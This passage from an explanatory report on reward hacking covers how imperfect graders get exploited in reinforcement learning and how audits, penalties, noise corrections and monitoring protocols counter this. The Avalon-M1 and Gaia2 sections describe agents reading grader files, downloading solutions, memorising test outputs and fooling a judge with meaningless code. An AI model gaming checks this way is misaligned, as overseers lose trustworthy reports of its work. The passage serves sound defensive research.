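Gupta and Joshi describe two runs in which researchers measured such a change. In one, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%, though a stronger judge showed no such trend. In the other, the model earned a reward for agreeing with its own most common answer. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

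### What the training record can't show

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record cannot reliably reveal wrong outputs that the grader accepts. The record includes the tasks, the outputs, the grader's verdicts and everything the training program computes from them, including the reward curve. Developers may be tempted to treat a rising reward curve as progress because it takes no extra work to plot.

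Suppose the company's agent writes two kinds of patch that pass the tests:

| Patch | Verdict | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | Accepted | 45% | 30% |
| Kind B | Accepted | 15% | 60% |
| All others | Rejected | 40% | 10% |

The score rises from 60% to 90%. What happens to the true pass rate depends on which kinds are correct:

- If both are correct, it rises from 60% to 90%.
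- If only A is correct, it falls from 45% to 30%.
- If only B is correct, it rises from 15% to 60%.

The record is the same in all three cases because the training program uses only the verdicts. An alarm that goes off in the second case would also go off in the first, where nothing is wrong. An automatic adjustment that makes B rarer would help in the second case but cause harm in the third. A KL penalty can't guarantee an improvement either, because it depends only on the policy and the verdicts.

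The proof rules out guarantees, but monitors can still be useful. An engineer who reads a patch of kind B may see at once that it stops the test program early. To see this, the engineer relies on knowledge of what correct code looks like, which the verdicts don't contain.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended correctly but was otherwise wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. In other runs, a trusted grader checked a random quarter of the accepted answers, and the training program used the results to make errors less likely. The model then answered 95.2% correctly, compared with 97.2% when the trusted grader checked every accepted answer. This exploit was unusually easy to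 learn and correct because the prompts supplied it and it always took the same form.

### Cancelling a false reward or penalising it

Trusted checks usually take too many resources to run on every output. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a limited number of them during training. The developer has to decide which accepted outputs to check and what reward to give when a check catches an exploit.

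The obvious choice is to give a caught exploit the same reward as any other failure. In the earlier group of eight attempts, three passed and five failed. If all three passes were exploits, this choice makes all eight rewards equal, and the agent learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead lower the exploit's reward as far below the failing reward as the passing reward is above it. With rewards of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, a caught exploit gets −1:

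| Reward for the three exploits | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not caught) | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| 0 (false reward cancelled) | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (exploit penalised) | −0.625 | +0.375 |

The difference matters because the checks miss most exploits. Suppose every group looks like this one and the company checks a third of them. If it only cancels the false rewards, exploits still receive two-thirds of their original push and keep spreading. If it penalises the exploits, the checked groups also offset an equal number of unchecked ones, so only a third of the push remains. Even with penalties, the company would have to check more than half of the groups at random to reverse the spread.

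### Which outputs to check first

Fewer checks can be enough if the company chooses the groups well. An exploit that is the only pass in a group of eight attempts has an advantage of 0.875, while each exploit in a group with seven passes has an advantage of 0.125. With seven checks, the company could cover either one group with seven passes or seven groups with one pass each. If all the passes are exploits, checking the seven groups reverses seven times as much of the push towards exploits.

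After each batch, Li and colleagues therefore sort the groups by number of passes. They check every pass in the groups with the fewest, then move up until they have checked a fixed share of all passing attempts. They prove that this order is the best among rules that check whole groups and use only the number of passes, provided that a check is worth no more in groups with many passes than in groups with few. The rule can fail once exploits have spread, because most exploits are then in groups with many passes.

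They tested the method in two environments:

- In the first, Qwen3-4B solved programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. It could cheat by defining its own `run_tests` function, which the grader then ran. The trusted grader was the problem's real test suite.
- The second was Khalifa and colleagues' Countdown-Code, in which Qwen2.5-3B could change the target number or the test. The trusted grader checked the answer against the original puzzle.

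The table shows the LeetCode results when the trainer penalised caught exploits and the budget was a third of passing attempts. Each run lasted 40 steps, and about a quarter of attempts were already exploits at the start.

| Attempts checked | Exploits in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Random single attempts | 46–56% |
| Random groups | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Close to 0% |

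The last method suppressed exploits within about ten steps in all three runs. It used about half as many checks as either random method, partly because fewer attempts passed as exploits disappeared. On new problems, exploits made up at most 0.3% of the agent's answers after training with this method, compared with 49% to 62% after random group checks. The share of problems solved correctly hardly differed, so the method nearly eliminated exploits without measurably improving the agent's programming.

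The penalty was essential. When Li and colleagues checked the eight groups with the fewest passes but only cancelled the false rewards, 46% of attempts were exploits at the end, compared with 0.04% when they added the penalty. Without the penalty, between 1% and 21% of attempts were exploits even when every passing attempt was checked. One likely reason is that some solutions defined their own tests but were also correct, so they kept earning rewards, which reinforced the habit.

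In Countdown-Code, checking the groups with the fewest passes came within about two points of a full audit's accuracy on new puzzles, with 28% of the checks. A standard statistical alternative checks attempts at random and divides each correction by the probability of a check, so that the average correction equals that of a full audit. A caught exploit then received a reward of −5.94 instead of −0.8. This method and a similar one for whole groups also suppressed exploits, but the agents ended 6 to 12 points less accurate. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the randomness of the updates and to which groups were checked.

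The checks also need to cover a large enough share of passing attempts. In LeetCode, checking 20% was enough, but 10% left an exploit rate above 40%. A much heavier penalty at 10% suppressed exploits for about 15 steps before they returned.

A developer can estimate before training whether the planned checks and penalties are strong enough to make exploits fade. Li and colleagues labelled the starting agent's attempts at about 1,000 tasks, applied the planned checks and penalties, and added up the advantages that exploits would receive. A negative total predicts that exploits will fade. The prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 they had registered in advance. However, the size of the total was a poor guide to the agent's quality, since one rule made the total more negative but produced a worse agent.

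These runs were short, used small models and had a cheap, reliable trusted grader. With 256 attempts per step and 60% passing, checking a third of the passing attempts would take about 2,000 checks over 40 steps. At 20 minutes per patch, engineers would need about 680 hours, so the company would probably have to use a stronger automated test suite instead. The agent could then learn to exploit any flaws that suite misses.

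Using the trusted grader for a few whole steps is less effective. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tried this with their trigger words. When they used the trusted grader every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the agent kept producing the trigger.

### Correcting for known error rates

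A company can instead use its trusted grader to measure the two error rates, then adjust every reward to allow for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

The backward correction replaces each reward *r* with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-a}{J}$$

where *a* is the false positive rate and *J* is Youden's index. In the company's audit, *a* was 8.6% and *J* was 0.79, so a pass now counts as 1.16 and a fail as −0.11. If errors are random, correct patches average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0.

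GRPO cancels this adjustment, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation undo any shift or change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. If the training program doesn't divide by a standard deviation at all, the correction multiplies every update by 1/*J*, or about 1.26 here, which has the same effect as taking larger steps with a weaker KL penalty.

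The forward correction needs only the false negative rate *b*. Weights of *b* for a pass and −(1 − *b*) for a fail have the required property:

$$\text{correct: } (1-b)b - b(1-b) = 0, \qquad \text{wrong: } ab - (1-a)(1-b) = -J$$

Correct outputs therefore stay *J* ahead of wrong ones, and setting the weights doesn't require knowing *a*. To estimate *b* during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck some of the answers that a rule-based grader rejects.

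When errors are random, an uncorrected reward already has the same gap of *J*, so neither correction changes which outputs the average update favours. The corrections can change only the size and noise of the updates, which may explain why the gains with real graders are modest. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from Cai and colleagues' corrections. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics, but only 0.1 and 1.5 points for two models in coding, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs.

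The error rates also have to be accurate. By El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, the company would need about 1,400 correct and 1,400 wrong outputs to be 95% sure of estimating *J* to within 10%. The researchers made their wrong examples by altering correct answers, and a grader may catch these errors more easily than an agent's real mistakes.

Both corrections assume that the grader's errors depend only on whether the output is correct and are otherwise random. Suppose the right answer to a task is 12 but the answer key says 7. The agent answers 12 in 20% of attempts, 7 in 40% and something else in the rest. The grader rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so *J* for this task is −0.5. If half of all tasks are like this and the agent solves 20% of the others, which have correct keys, the overall *J* is still +0.25. A backward correction based on that figure would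 multiply every update by four, including those that train the agent to answer 7.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this kind of error. They built an answer key from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers, after removing the 16.4% that were actually right. Training the same model on this key led to 9 points lower accuracy on MATH-500 than training on correct answers. However, the average reward was 149% higher, because the model already tended to give the answers in the key. A developer comparing only the reward curves would have preferred the key of wrong answers.

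Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with half of the keys wrong and gave it the true error rates. Even so, neither it nor four other modified training methods consistently improved on ordinary GRPO. All five scored 3 to 7 points below training on correct keys.

The forward correction also failed on mistakes made by people. Zhu and Kang took 600 tasks that ask for a database query, found errors in 62% of the reference answers and fixed them. Five models trained on the original answers scored 6 to 12 points lower than models trained on the fixed ones. With the forward correction, models trained on the original answers still scored 5 to 16 points lower.

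### Repairing graders during a run

Repairs can continue throughout a large training run. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments. They audited the environments before training but still made 305 fixes during the run, across 114 repositories that hold the code for the tasks and graders. They write that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because they first noticed many kinds of problem in the agents' work.

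Every one to three days, they examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions for:

- impossible results, such as two final grades for one session;
- sessions lost to technical failures;
- suspicious commands, such as reading the grader's files or downloading code;
- many sessions with exactly the same score, and the three best sessions in each environment.

The last check works because a trick that earns a fixed reward produces many identical scores. In a task to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs, 53 of 225 sessions scored exactly 28.74. A program could earn that score, 75% of the best legitimate result, by printing "error" for every input. Zarov and colleagues fixed many such tasks by scoring them with Youden's index, which is zero for a program that gives the same answer to every input.

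The table shows some of the problems they fixed. An environment can appear in more than one row.

| Problem | Environments |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed answers or hidden tests | 60 |
| The grader gave wrong verdicts or the task was broken | 34 |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| The agent passed the work to an existing program | 15 |
| The agent could recover the solution from files, old versions or the internet | 14 |

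Agents often found another shortcut after one was blocked. After Zarov and colleagues removed later versions of the software from one set of coding tasks, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In another environment, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. One agent stored the expected outputs for the available test programs in a table. The environment had changed the variable names and spacing to prevent this, but the agent ignored both when looking up a program. It scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289.

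Some of the 305 fixes were for ordinary software faults, and Zarov and colleagues didn't train a comparison model without the fixes. Their report shows how much maintenance a large run can need, but not how much the fixes improved the agent. Some fixes blocked legitimate work. Because each fix changes the reward, a later drop in the reward curve doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has become worse.

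A grader that combines exact rules with a language-model judge can also be exploited. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) used such a grader for assistants that operate simulated phone apps. During training, an agent learned to fill its messages to the user with increasingly complex, meaningless code, and the judge accepted these messages as correct answers. Adding a check on message style stopped this exploit, and Froger and colleagues saw no further hacking in later experiments.

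In a hand-labelled set of 450 attempts, 99% of those the grader accepted were correct. The attempts came from agents running the benchmark, so the figure doesn't measure how reliable the grader would be with an agent trained to exploit it.

### A protocol for monitoring

The company can't measure the angle required by the theoretical stopping rule described earlier, so it has to base its own rule on trusted checks. The steps below combine such a rule with several of Gupta and Joshi's reporting recommendations.

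1. **Separate the graders.** Use one grader for rewards and a different one for evaluation, on tasks that the agent never trains on. The evaluation grader shouldn't share the first one's test files or judge model.
2. **Measure both error rates at the start and end.** Have a trusted grader label accepted and rejected outputs from the current policy each time.
3. **Plot a trusted score beside the reward.** Record it at fixed intervals, and investigate if the reward rises while the trusted score doesn't.
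4. **Fix the stopping rule before training.** Write down how many outputs to check, what result stops the run and which checkpoint (saved version of the agent) to return to.
5. **Report the whole run.** Include the final checkpoint as well as the best one, the variation between repeated runs and every change to the grader.

The company could check 300 accepted patches at each interval and stop training if 30 or more are wrong. In its first audit, 15 of 300 were wrong, or 5%. If the true share stays at 5%, chance alone would trigger the rule less than once in 1,000 checks. If the share rises to 15%, a single check would trigger it about 99% of the time. The true pass rate is a less sensitive signal, because a 5-point change in a rate near 60% is hard to distinguish from noise with 300 patches. The company should still track it, since an agent can get worse without producing more accepted errors.

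The trusted grader needs checking too. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, agents trained with rewards from one set of judges also learned to fool the stronger judge meant to measure their true quality. Engineers should read some of the highest-scoring outputs themselves, even if both graders' scores agree.

If the company repeatedly chooses checkpoints by a trusted score, the tasks behind that score become a selection set. The company should therefore score the chosen checkpoint on new tasks before reporting a result.
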